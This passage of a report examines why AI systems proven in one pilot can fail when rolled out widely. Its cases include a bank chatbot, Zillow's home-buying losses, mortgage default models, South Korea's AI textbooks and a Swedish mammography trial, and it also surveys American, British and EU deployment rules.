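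The bank could have measured the bot's effect by sending a random share of callers straight to a person and comparing how much staff time the two groups used, including time spent on people who rang back within a week because the bot hadn't helped. A simpler precaution would have been to keep the 45 staff until the workload had fallen for several months. If a bank cuts jobs first and the bot then works poorly, the people who could have taken over its calls have already left.

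### When the market moves

The Commonwealth Bank could reverse its decision within weeks, but Zillow, an American property website, had thousands of houses to sell when it reversed its own. In 2018 it had launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes, renovated them and resold them. To make a sensible offer, it had to forecast what a house would sell for up to six months later.

Zillow's home-buying business lost money even as its revenue grew. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that revenue was up 531% in the third quarter of 2021, the last full quarter before the closure. In that quarter the business bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032. It lost about $304 million because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 2 November Zillow (2021) announced that it would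 close the business and that it planned to cut a quarter of its workforce of more than 6,400.

House prices had been rising fast and then slowed, as Fortune (2021) describes. Early profits in a rising market can't show whether the pricing model is any good, because rising prices can hide bad forecasts. Suppose a company pays $410,000 for a house worth $400,000. If prices rise by 5% before it sells, it gets $420,000 and makes a profit despite overpaying. If prices stay flat, it loses $10,000 before costs.

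Sellers can make the problem worse. If a model values half of all houses 5% too high and half 5% too low, a test on all houses will show an average error of zero. But owners who know what their homes are worth will accept the high offers and refuse the low ones, so the company will overpay by 5% on every house it buys.

The number of houses Zillow had also mattered, because its forecasts could have stayed as accurate as in 2018 and still become too risky to rely on. Zillow planned to sell 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). If prices came in 5% below forecast, a company with 100 such houses would lose $2 million, while Zillow, with about 9,800, would lose $196 million. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that further growth would bring "too much earnings and balance-sheet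 volatility".

There were warnings before the closure. Zillow was buying three houses for each one it sold, and in October it stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, blaming a backlog of renovations. A backlog ties up money, and it also lengthens the period the forecast has to cover, because houses wait longer for a builder.

Zillow could have tested its pricing by comparing its forecasts with eventual sale prices, separately for homes whose owners accepted its offers and homes whose owners refused and sold to someone else. If the forecasts were too high for the first group and too low for the second, Zillow tended to buy the homes it had overvalued. It could also have calculated each month how much it would lose if every unsold house fetched 5% or 10% less than forecast, and stopped buying when that loss became more than it could afford. This check doesn't require predicting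 when the market will turn.

### When people adapt to the model

Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, rating agencies and investors used statistical models to predict how many American home loans would default. The models did badly on subprime mortgages, which are loans to riskier borrowers. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) attributes this to a change in how lenders behaved as more of them sold their loans to investors, a practice called securitisation.

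A lender that keeps a loan will lose money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to look closely. It might learn that the applicant's job is at risk, or that someone has inflated the valuation of the house. Rajan and colleagues call this soft information, because an outsider can't verify it. Investors who buy loans see only hard information, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. They won't pay extra for a loan whose lender made careful enquiries. A lender that expects to sell the loan therefore has little reason to make them, and people it would once have turned down start to get loans. These borrowers default more often than earlier borrowers with the same credit scores.

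Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was less common, and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. The model predicted that about 6% of loans issued in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. It underestimated the default rate by 14.7 percentage points for loans from 2005 and by 25.5 points for those from 2006. Refitting the model each year with all the loans up to the previous year reduced these last two errors to 8.3 and 15.1 points, so regular retraining helped but still left large errors.

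Falling house prices were partly responsible for the model's error. But the model also predicted too few defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2004, whose first two years came before prices fell nationally. Rajan and colleagues then gave the model each state's actual change in house prices over the two years after a loan, which no forecaster could have known at the time, and about half of the error remained.

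Two other checks support their explanation. When they tested a model of loans with little paperwork on loans from 1999 and 2000, before lenders had changed much, its average error was almost zero. From 2003 on, errors were substantially larger for loans with little paperwork than for fully documented ones, although both kinds were common in the same areas. One would expect this if lenders had stopped making enquiries, which matter most when there are few documents. These results come from the 2009 draft, and Rajan and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the 2015 published version.

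Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. A pattern that held under one set of incentives may break down when those incentives change. The default models weren't a pilot, but they had worked on early loans, and the market then relied on them for far more loans that were made differently.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that securitisation is the main reason why default models lose accuracy. They tested models on millions of mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including ones that investors never bought. Both traditional and machine-learning models quickly became less accurate on later loans, even after 2008, when the kind of securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. They think the more general cause is the changing link between what a lender knows at the start and what later happens to borrowers' finances and house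 prices. Training on loans from both good and bad years generally made the traditional models more stable, but did little for the machine-learning method they tested.

Both explanations could be right. The comparison between loans with and without full paperwork is good evidence that lenders' behaviour mattered in the 2000s, but the failures after 2008 show that a model can go wrong even when lenders don't change their behaviour. Either way, a model's accuracy on last year's borrowers doesn't prove that it will work on next year's, especially if using it will change who applies or how bank staff treat applicants.

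Investors could have noticed the change in lenders' behaviour well before the defaults. In 1997, borrowers' credit scores and relative loan sizes explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders were ignoring nearly everything else they could have found out. Investors could have tested for this without waiting years for defaults, by paying experienced loan officers to check the jobs, incomes and house valuations behind a random sample of new loans and comparing the results with those for older loans that had the same scores.

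A bank that tries an AI credit model at five branches will probably see few brokers tailoring applications to it, because they have no reason to study a model that decides only a handful of their cases. Once it decides all of them, they will soon learn which answers get a loan approved. To detect this, the bank can keep sending a small random share of applications to staff for a full check and watch whether applicants with the same score are getting riskier.

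### South Korea's AI textbooks

A system can also spread faster than support for it. In March 2025, South Korea introduced digital AI textbooks, meant to adapt lessons to each pupil, for three primary and middle school year groups and the first year of high school. The government had planned to make them compulsory. After teachers and parents objected, it had switched in January to a one-year voluntary trial, according to Scroll.in.

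The launch therefore also served as a very large pilot. The education ministry showed reporters 76 approved textbooks the year before the launch, according to the Korea Herald's *AI textbook in classrooms*. It is unclear whether any school had used the finished products in ordinary lessons by March. The trial lasted one semester instead of a year. In August parliament revoked the products' legal status as textbooks, and the share of schools using them fell from 37% to 19%.

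Much of that reversal was political. Yoon Suk-yeol, who had championed the textbooks as president, lost office in April after trying to impose martial law. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, had campaigned on a promise to cancel the policy. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down AI education* attributes the end of the reform to resistance in parliament from Lee's side.

The vote also changed who paid, because schools lost the basis for government funding once the products were no longer textbooks. Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'* reported that subscription fees in the range of 50,000 won would rise to about 100,000 won, and that use was likely to drop to 2% or 3% of schools. The actual figure of 19% is far above that forecast. Asia News Network's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* suggests that this is partly because some schools had already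 secured money for the second semester. The fall from 37% to 19% is therefore very weak evidence about whether the textbooks helped pupils learn.

But politics doesn't explain the weak start. In February, before lessons began and while Yoon's government was still in charge, only 32% of schools had chosen the textbooks or planned to, according to Asia Business Daily's *Low Adoption Rate of AI Digital Textbooks... Daegu Achieves 100%*. The figure was 24% in Seoul and 100% in Daegu. A gap that wide probably reflects the attitudes of local education offices more than teachers' opinions of the product. In launch week the ministry reported 33% adoption, and Viet Nam News' *AI digital textbooks in South Korea off to shaky start* (2025) attributes the slow progress to administrative and technical problems.

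Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea* reports that schools using the textbooks complained of software glitches, factual errors and extra work for teachers, whose workload the textbooks were supposed to reduce. These complaints don't show how common the problems were or whether they would have faded. Politics probably decided when the policy ended and how sharply use then fell, and the policy had few defenders because preparation had been hurried and schools were reluctant.

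Two-thirds of schools declined the AI textbooks once they had a choice, and the reluctance was visible before the launch. The ministry had already dropped AI textbooks for Korean and home economics after hearing objections, and delayed those for social studies and science until 2027, according to the World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). It had also set aside $760 million over three years to train teachers, which suggests it expected them to need a lot of help.

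A better test would have put the finished textbooks into a few dozen randomly chosen schools for a full year, with only the technical help that every school would later get. Similar schools would have kept using paper textbooks. The ministry could then have compared the two groups' test scores, lessons lost to technical faults and teachers' working hours. A year's delay would have cost little compared with the more than 1.2 trillion won (about £650 million) of public money spent on the project and the further 800 billion won invested by publishers.

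At the end of that year, the ministry could also have asked each principal whether the school would keep the textbooks if it had to pay for them itself. No classroom trial could have predicted martial law or an election, but a school that depends on a subsidy can still find out what the subscription would cost without it, and keep its paper textbooks until it knows it can afford to continue.

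## What current rules require before deployment

Few of the checks described so far are legal requirements. In most sectors, an organisation can expand from one successful pilot to all its sites without breaking any rule about evidence, although general laws on negligence, privacy and discrimination still apply. Among the rules that do exist, medical device law mostly binds the company that makes a system, while American rules for banks, schools and federal agencies apply to the organisation that uses it.

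### Medicine

A company needs authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling most AI systems that diagnose or treat patients. Most of these systems take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route often doesn't require a trial in patients, which helps explain why few authorised AI devices have an evaluation of clinical effectiveness. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence.

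The FDA's most specific advice on transfer is in draft guidance from January 2025. The FDA says test data should generally come from sites that did not help develop the model, and that relying on a single site is "generally not appropriate". It suggests that three geographically diverse American sites may be enough. It also asks for results by site, equipment and patient group, and warns about local differences in data. For example, a hospital and a manufacturer may both record "sex", but one means sex at birth and the other what patients report.

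Three sites are much better than one, but they say little about a fourth. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.80, 0.83 and 0.86 at three hospitals. The average is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.03. With only three results, the 95% range for the next hospital is:

0.83 ± (4.3 × 0.03 × √(1 + 1/3)) = roughly 0.68 to 0.98

The 4.3 replaces the usual 2 because three results are too few to measure the spread well. The range is so wide that a hospital would still need its own test.

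The guidance isn't binding, and it is still a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. An earlier FDA list put it in the second tier.

The rules on updates are more developed. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the final guidance on "predetermined change control plans" that the FDA issued in August 2025. A maker can describe in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. A hospital may therefore legally be running a different version from the one in the published study, so it should ask the vendor for the plan and the test results for each update.

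FDA authorisation does not require a hospital to test the device on its own patients, or to repeat a pilot before expanding the device's use from one department to 20 hospitals. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but a slow loss of accuracy can easily go unreported because nobody links it to an injury. Some software is outside the device rules. An AI scribe that only drafts notes generally doesn't need authorisation, and neither does some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for its advice themselves.

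A pilot of an unauthorised device is a clinical investigation, which has its own rules on ethical review and consent. If the study poses a significant risk, it also needs the FDA's approval. Piloting an authorised device for its authorised purpose is usually ordinary use.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments and technologies are worth paying for. Its evidence standards framework for digital health, which it extended to AI in 2022, is usually stricter than FDA clearance. Under the framework, tools that guide diagnosis or treatment need a good study showing better outcomes, evidence that the benefits appear in British practice, and an agreed plan for tracking use and performance. A smaller set of standards covers early deployment, while a company is still collecting evidence. The framework is not law, so companies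 have to meet it only when a buyer insists, and it doesn't require a separate test at each hospital.

### Finance

For 15 years, American banks followed guidance called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it in April 2026, with the agreement of two other banking regulators. The good practice it describes would also suit a hospital. Under this guidance, banks generally validate a model before first using it, have independent experts challenge it, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it. They do the same for models they buy, even if the vendor won't share the code. A bank that extends a model beyond its original use should consider analyzing the new use further.

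None of this is compulsory. The guidance says that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and agents, including the drafting tools and chatbots that many banks now want to pilot, and tells banks to rely on their own risk management for these. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so a bank system that worked like Robodebt would probably not count as a model.

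The guidance doesn't exempt pilots, but two of its provisions could make a pilot easier to run. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete, if it informs the people concerned of the model's limitations and adds controls such as a cap on use. A bank can also apply lighter checks to a model it considers immaterial, based on the model's purpose and how much business relies on it. A credit model might qualify while it handles 1% of applications in a pilot, but it would not once it handles all of them. Under the guidance, banks should watch for conditions that would make an immaterial model material, and a rollout is an obvious example.

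Britain's equivalent is SS1/23, a statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority that took effect in May 2024. It covers banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The regulator expects these banks to have their models independently validated. SS1/23 is unusually clear that a bank using a bought-in model should check that the vendor's data are relevant to its own business and monitor the model against its own results. The statement is not a statute, but unlike the American guidance, it does not promise that banks can ignore it without criticism. Its definition of a model includes models with qualitative outputs, so it could cover some generative tools.

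Both documents use "outcomes" narrowly, to mean whether borrowers defaulted as often as the model predicted. Neither covers whether the model left the bank or its customers better off, which is the third of the four claims behind a rollout.

### Education

American schools have a rule that looks directly at whether pupils benefit. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 defines four tiers of evidence for programmes that schools buy with certain federal funds. The Department of Education's guidance adds recommendations that are not binding:

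| Tier | What the law asks for | What the guidance adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong | One well-designed experiment with a significant benefit | At least 350 pupils, more than one site, and pupils and settings like the school's own |
| 2. Moderate | One well-designed comparison without random assignment, with a significant benefit | The same size and number of sites, and either pupils or settings like the school's own |
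| 3. Promising | One well-designed correlational study that adjusts for selection bias, with a significant benefit | No minimum size or number of sites |
| 4. Demonstrates a rationale | Research that gives good reason to expect a benefit, and continuing efforts to study the effects | A written account of how the programme should work |

The guidance's threshold of 350 pupils is higher than the 300 that Holt cited in his article on maths programs. The guidance defines a "site" as a school district, locality or state, so two schools in the same district count as one site.

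The tiers are less demanding in practice than they look. Federal money for improving struggling schools requires evidence from one of the top three tiers, so a single correlational study from one district can be enough. Such a study could compare heavy users of a maths program with other pupils, but adjusting for earlier test scores can't fully remove differences in motivation. The law also doesn't say how recent the study must be, so results for an older version of an AI tutor might still count.

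The fourth tier suits a pilot because it lets a school try something promising as long as somebody studies the effects. But a school can stay in that tier indefinitely, and a school that buys an AI tutor from its ordinary local budget doesn't have to meet any tier.

### Public administration

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, with a clear exemption for pilots. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A tool that decides who gets a benefit would normally qualify, while one that drafts routine letters might not.

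Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects what it expects in the real world, and write an assessment of its purpose, expected benefits, data and risks. If the vendor won't share its code or data, the agency must find another way to test, such as sending queries to the system and checking the answers. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it, and give people a way to appeal. The memorandum doesn't require results from another agency or office, or a trial showing that the expected benefits occur.

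A pilot can skip these minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. Where possible, the agency should still follow the practices and let people choose whether to take part. The exemption makes sense for a real pilot, since an agency can't report live results before using the system. But an agency could keep expanding a system while still calling it a pilot. The memorandum sets no maximum number of people or months, so the limits depend largely on the officer who certifies the pilot. That officer can also waive individual practices for a full rollout, with written reasons, if following them would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work.

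M-25-21 covers only federal agencies. A state benefits office or a city council is subject to its state's laws instead, even if it buys the same software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI playbook recommends checking external validity and recording the conditions in which a system has been tested, but that advice is voluntary, as Mukundan and colleagues point out.

### The EU AI Act

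The European Union's AI Act covers all four sectors. It puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness, evaluate pupils' learning or decide who is eligible for public benefits, as well as many medical devices. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must manage risks, test against measures chosen in advance, and use data suited to where customers will use the systems. They must also tell customers how accurate the systems are and monitor them after launch.

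Most of those duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them:

| System | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for credit, education and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

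The National Law Review warns organisations not to read the change as a general pause. For example, Europe's medical device law already covers medical AI, and the Act's bans on certain uses already apply. Providers and users must also take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the 2026 regulation no longer requires them to ensure any particular level.

The Act calls an organisation that uses a system a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties for high-risk systems. Deployers will have to monitor the system as the instructions describe and, where relevant, inform the provider. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. This data requirement is weaker than a duty to test accuracy locally, because a hospital could give a sepsis model representative records and still not know how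 many cases it misses.

The Act also has a special procedure for testing a high-risk system on real people before it goes on sale. The provider submits a plan to the national authority covering the test's aims, methods, places, people and duration. *Article 60* limits a test to six months, with a possible extension. The European Commission's *Recital 141* lists informed consent among the safeguards. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and inspectors can arrive unannounced. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act excludes other research and testing before a product goes on sale, but this exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

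This procedure won't cover most pilots that buyers run. A school that tries out an AI tutor already on the market is using the product, so the ordinary duties will apply to the school once they take effect, however small the pilot is.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must act | Results from an independent site | Test on local data | Evidence on outcomes | Monitoring after launch | Lighter for pilots |
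|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules and guidance | Mostly the maker | Advised in draft | No | Sometimes | Serious harms must be reported; accuracy checks advised for some devices | No; unauthorised devices have research rules |
| NICE framework (advice) | The maker, if a buyer asks | Evidence from British practice | Not at each site | Yes, for higher-risk tools | Yes | Yes, fewer standards |
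| Federal Reserve guidance (not enforceable) | The bank | No | Advised | Accuracy of predictions only | Advised | Only if immaterial or urgent |
| SS1/23 (expectations) | The bank | No | Yes, through the bank's own results | Accuracy of predictions only | Yes | No specific exemption |
| Every Student Succeeds Act | Schools spending certain federal funds | Advised for tiers 1 and 2 | No | Yes, for tiers 1 to 3 | Only for tier 4 | Tier 4 can serve as one |
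| M-25-21 | The federal agency | No | Yes, under realistic conditions | Expected benefits only | Yes | Yes, exempt under conditions |
| European Union AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, with some duties for the deployer | No | Only representative input data | No | Yes, by both | Special procedure before sale |

No row in the table has a firm "yes" in all three columns: independent site, local test and outcomes. A buyer who follows every applicable rule may therefore have checked only one or two of the four claims behind a rollout.

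### Where evidence from one site is enough

In most of these sectors, organisations can lawfully expand their use of an AI system based on results from one site. An American school can buy an AI tutor for every pupil after a trial in one classroom, if it uses local money. A small bank can extend a credit model from one branch to all of them without breaching the federal guidance, though lending laws still apply. A hospital group can extend an authorised device from one hospital to the rest. The law sets no fixed minimum number of test sites for FDA clearance, although a maker that tested its device at only one would be going against the agency's draft advice.

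The European Union has an unusual exemption for high-risk systems already on sale. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For example, a company that sells a credit model to one bank in November 2027 could sell the same model to 500 more banks in the 2030s, and neither the company nor those banks would have the Act's high-risk duties for it. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities but has no end date for private buyers.

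The grace period gives providers a reason not to change an old design. That is a poor incentive for credit models, which quickly became less accurate on later loans in Kiefer and Mayock's study. Routine retraining may not count as a significant change of design, but a provider that isn't sure may avoid retraining. A bank that buys such a model should ask when the first unit went on sale and whether the model has ever had a high-risk assessment.

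### Why regulators leave room

The European Union says it delayed the duties because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national bodies that would check them, which made compliance more costly than expected. That is a good reason to postpone duties that nobody could yet assess properly, but a much weaker reason for the grace period, which will still exempt old designs long after the standards exist. The regulation says its changes do not reduce the level of protection, but that is hard to accept for systems that will never have to meet the new duties.

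The European Commission supports real-world tests because it wants to speed up development, with consent and other safeguards for the people involved. This seems reasonable, since a ban on early live tests would leave buyers with only benchmarks and old records as evidence.

American regulators stress flexibility. The Federal Reserve argues that a practice that works at one bank may be wrong for another with different risks. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, and its device chief, Michelle Tarver, said that patients and clinicians deserve rules that keep pace with innovation. The FDA (2026) also acknowledged that generative AI devices may bring risks that older software doesn't.

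The agency received conflicting advice in more than 500 comments on that paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Among the business responses, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but delay can harm patients. For example, if a rule had kept a good eye-screening tool out of Thailand's clinics for years, some people would have lost their sight.

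Mukundan and colleagues reply that a system's benefits should count in its favour only as far as evidence supports them. They want any institution that makes consequential decisions with AI to write a "validity case" stating the exact claim the institution relies on, the evidence for it, and the people and settings that evidence covers. If the evidence fell short, the institution would have to narrow the use, find more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions it had already made.

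One example is software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs. Close agreement with specialists' diagnoses supports using the software to detect the disease, but using it to decide referrals in a particular clinic needs further evidence, as problems with poor-quality photographs in Thailand showed.

Both positions allow requirements to vary with risk. The Chamber wants stricter treatment for devices that act alone and can do serious harm, and a validity case could be a page long for a tool that does neither. They mainly disagree about who should bear the risk while evidence is missing. Under most current rules, patients, pupils and claimants at the new sites bear it, and they seldom know that the evidence came from somewhere else. What the law now requires doesn't settle how much evidence each kind of decision deserves.

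### What reporting guidelines add

"CONSORT-AI compliant" in a vendor's brochure means only that researchers reported a trial in a certain way, though buyers sometimes mistake it for a kind of approval. CONSORT-AI is a reporting guideline, a checklist that experts agree on so that readers can judge a study. Journals often require such checklists, but they set no minimum accuracy or benefit, so a study can meet every reporting requirement and still show that a tool is useless.

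| Guideline | Kind of study | What it helps a buyer find |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Building or testing a prediction model | Where the data came from, how the study defined a true case, and whether accuracy varied between sites |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale live use | Who used the tool, how it fitted into their work, and what errors and safety problems arose |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | Which version the trial tested, what skills users needed, and how staff acted on the output |

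DECIDE-AI, the guideline by Vasey and colleagues, is the one best suited to pilots. SPIRIT-AI covers trial plans and CONSORT-AI covers trial results, so a buyer can compare a trial's plan with its report to see whether the researchers changed the main outcome. The FDA's draft lists all three guidelines as resources for planning and reporting studies, but it doesn't require companies to follow them.

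All of these guidelines are for medicine, but a bank, school or benefits office can use most of the questions. Its contract could require the vendor to answer them in a report, even where no law does. The contract could also fill other gaps in the rules, for instance by requiring the vendor to supply results for each site, give notice of every update and allow a silent run on the buyer's own cases before the full price is due.

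## Deciding how much evidence to demand

The law mostly lets buyers decide how much evidence is enough, and experts disagree about how much they should demand. Some would put promising systems to use now and learn from the results. Others would accept a model that passes a test on a site's own cases, provided the site keeps repeating the test. Still others want wide use to wait for independent trials at several sites, measuring outcomes that matter to people. Most of the argument has been about medicine, but banks, schools and benefits offices face the same choice.

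### Deploying now and learning from use

The case for speed rests on how badly people fare without AI. *Our Penicillin Moment*, an essay on medical AI, points out that 100 million Americans have no usual source of care. It concedes that each study of medical AI is narrow, but argues that together they justify urgent action, because good clinical judgment for everyone could save millions of lives. Bob Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that AI doesn't need to be perfect, according to KFF's *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn*. In a village without a doctor, AI should be compared with having no doctor at all.

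It is also hard for trials to keep up with the technology. Stanford Medicine (2025) notes that developers can update a sepsis algorithm weekly and that a generative model can change daily. For chatbots, it is too late to demand trials before wide use, because many doctors already use them. Topol, in *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, cites a March 2026 survey of 1,700 doctors in which 72% used generative AI for something and 35% used it for direct patient care.

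The trouble with this position is that people can use a system for years without learning whether it works. Rudzicz (2026), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI*, cites a count of 4,609 papers on language models in clinical medicine from January 2022 to September 2025, of which 19 were prospective randomised trials. Once every ward has a tool, a hospital has no ward without it for comparison, so if patients do worse, it can't tell whether the cause is the tool or a bad flu season. Useless tools also do harm because they take money and clinicians' time away from care that works, as Hossein Estiri argues in a 2026 commentary for the National Academy of Medicine.

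An invented example shows when a trial is worth the delay. Suppose a tool has a 70% chance of saving ten lives a month and a 30% chance of costing ten. A hospital group can use it for everyone at once, in which case nobody will find out which is true. Or it can run a six-month trial, give the tool to half the patients, and keep it only if it works. The expected number of lives saved depends on how long the group will use the tool:

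| Months in use, including any trial | Use it for everyone now | Trial first |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 12 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 240 | 390 |

The trial saves more lives if the tool will be in use for more than ten months. If the tool instead had a 95% chance of working, it would have to be in use for more than five years for the trial to save more lives. So the case for skipping a trial is strongest when a tool is very likely to help or when something quite different will soon replace it.

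### Testing at every site, and testing again

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, want every site to test a model before using it and at intervals afterwards. They object to treating a good result on one or a few outside datasets as proof that a model will work anywhere. Patients and care differ so much between places, they say, that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

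Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local study before use, and two of their examples support repeating it. In the first, researchers used 24 groups of patients in 16 countries to test a model that predicts death from COVID. At a new site, deaths could plausibly range from about a quarter of the number predicted to almost twice that number. In the second, models built on 2003 data to predict kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals increasingly overestimated risk up to 2012, though their AUROC stayed around 0.75. A hospital that tested such a model only in 2003 would have missed the problem.

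Small sites may lack the data to fix the problems they find. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a readmission model at one large urban hospital and two mostly rural ones in Tennessee. By statistical guidelines, the rural hospitals needed about 16,500 and 15,300 patients to recalibrate the model, but they had 3,187 and 905. Pooling the data from all three hospitals barely helped, because the urban hospital supplied 88% to 97% of the records.

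But checking a model takes far fewer patients than recalibrating it. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. If 15% of the 905 patients had to return to hospital, there would be about 136 cases, enough for a rough check. A small hospital that finds a problem could ask the vendor for a correction or decline to use the model.

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they already check its accuracy. In a survey by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 said they had checked the accuracy of at least some models, and 71% said they had checked most or all. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* warns that rural hospitals and those in deprived areas check less often, so a rule that relied on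 local testing alone would protect their patients least.

People who want trials object, more seriously, that an accurate model may not help anyone. Youssef and colleagues reply that local validation can also measure usefulness, including costs and disruption to work. That is plausible for staff time, but one site seldom has enough serious outcomes to show whether AI reduces them. A breast clinic that screens 10,000 women would expect about 18 of them to have a cancer diagnosed before their next screening. If AI cut that number by 12%, there would be about two fewer, but chance alone often changes such a count by four.

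### Waiting for trials of outcomes

*Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises a report by Stanford and Harvard researchers who want AI to meet the same standards of evidence as any other clinical intervention. The report describes a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI. Nearly half of the studies used exam-style questions, and only 5% used real patient data. Proxy measures can also mislead, as at Penda's clinics, where better notes brought no clear gain in patients' health.

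One objection to demanding good trials is that they take years, and by the report's own account, newer models have superseded many of those it covers. A trial's results in one country may also have little relevance to another. The largest trial of AI in cancer screening is a good test of both objections.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for regular mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each one. From April 2021 to December 2022, the trial described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women at four sites to this standard reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious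 areas on images with higher scores.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and either before the next screening or within two years.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
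| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Few AI systems have evidence this good. The trial took place within an ordinary national programme and excluded almost nobody. The researchers kept 342 women in the AI group even though the software failed to process their mammograms, so the results include the effect of these failures. The same 16 radiologists read mammograms from both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. The government and cancer charities funded the trial. One weakness is that the radiologists knew when they had AI support, which may have changed how carefully they looked.

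The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is less decisive than it looks. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The extra detections alone would have raised the share found at screening to 78.4%, even if interval cancers hadn't fallen. Many of the extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most were small invasive cancers that hadn't reached the lymph nodes, with no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers. This suggests that many were worth finding, but only later screening rounds can show whether they were.

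The 12% fall in interval cancers could also be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out a 20% rise, which they narrowly did. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that they had not designed the trial to show that AI was better on this measure. Interval cancers are a proxy for deaths, though Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science that they are a very good one.

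### What waiting cost

The final results came almost five years after the first woman joined, but the researchers published useful evidence much earlier, in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives these early results, which cover the first 80,033 women.

| Published | New result, with AI and without | What it supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.1 and 5.1 cancers found per 1,000 women; 44% fewer readings | Using AI to save radiologists' time, since detection had not fallen |
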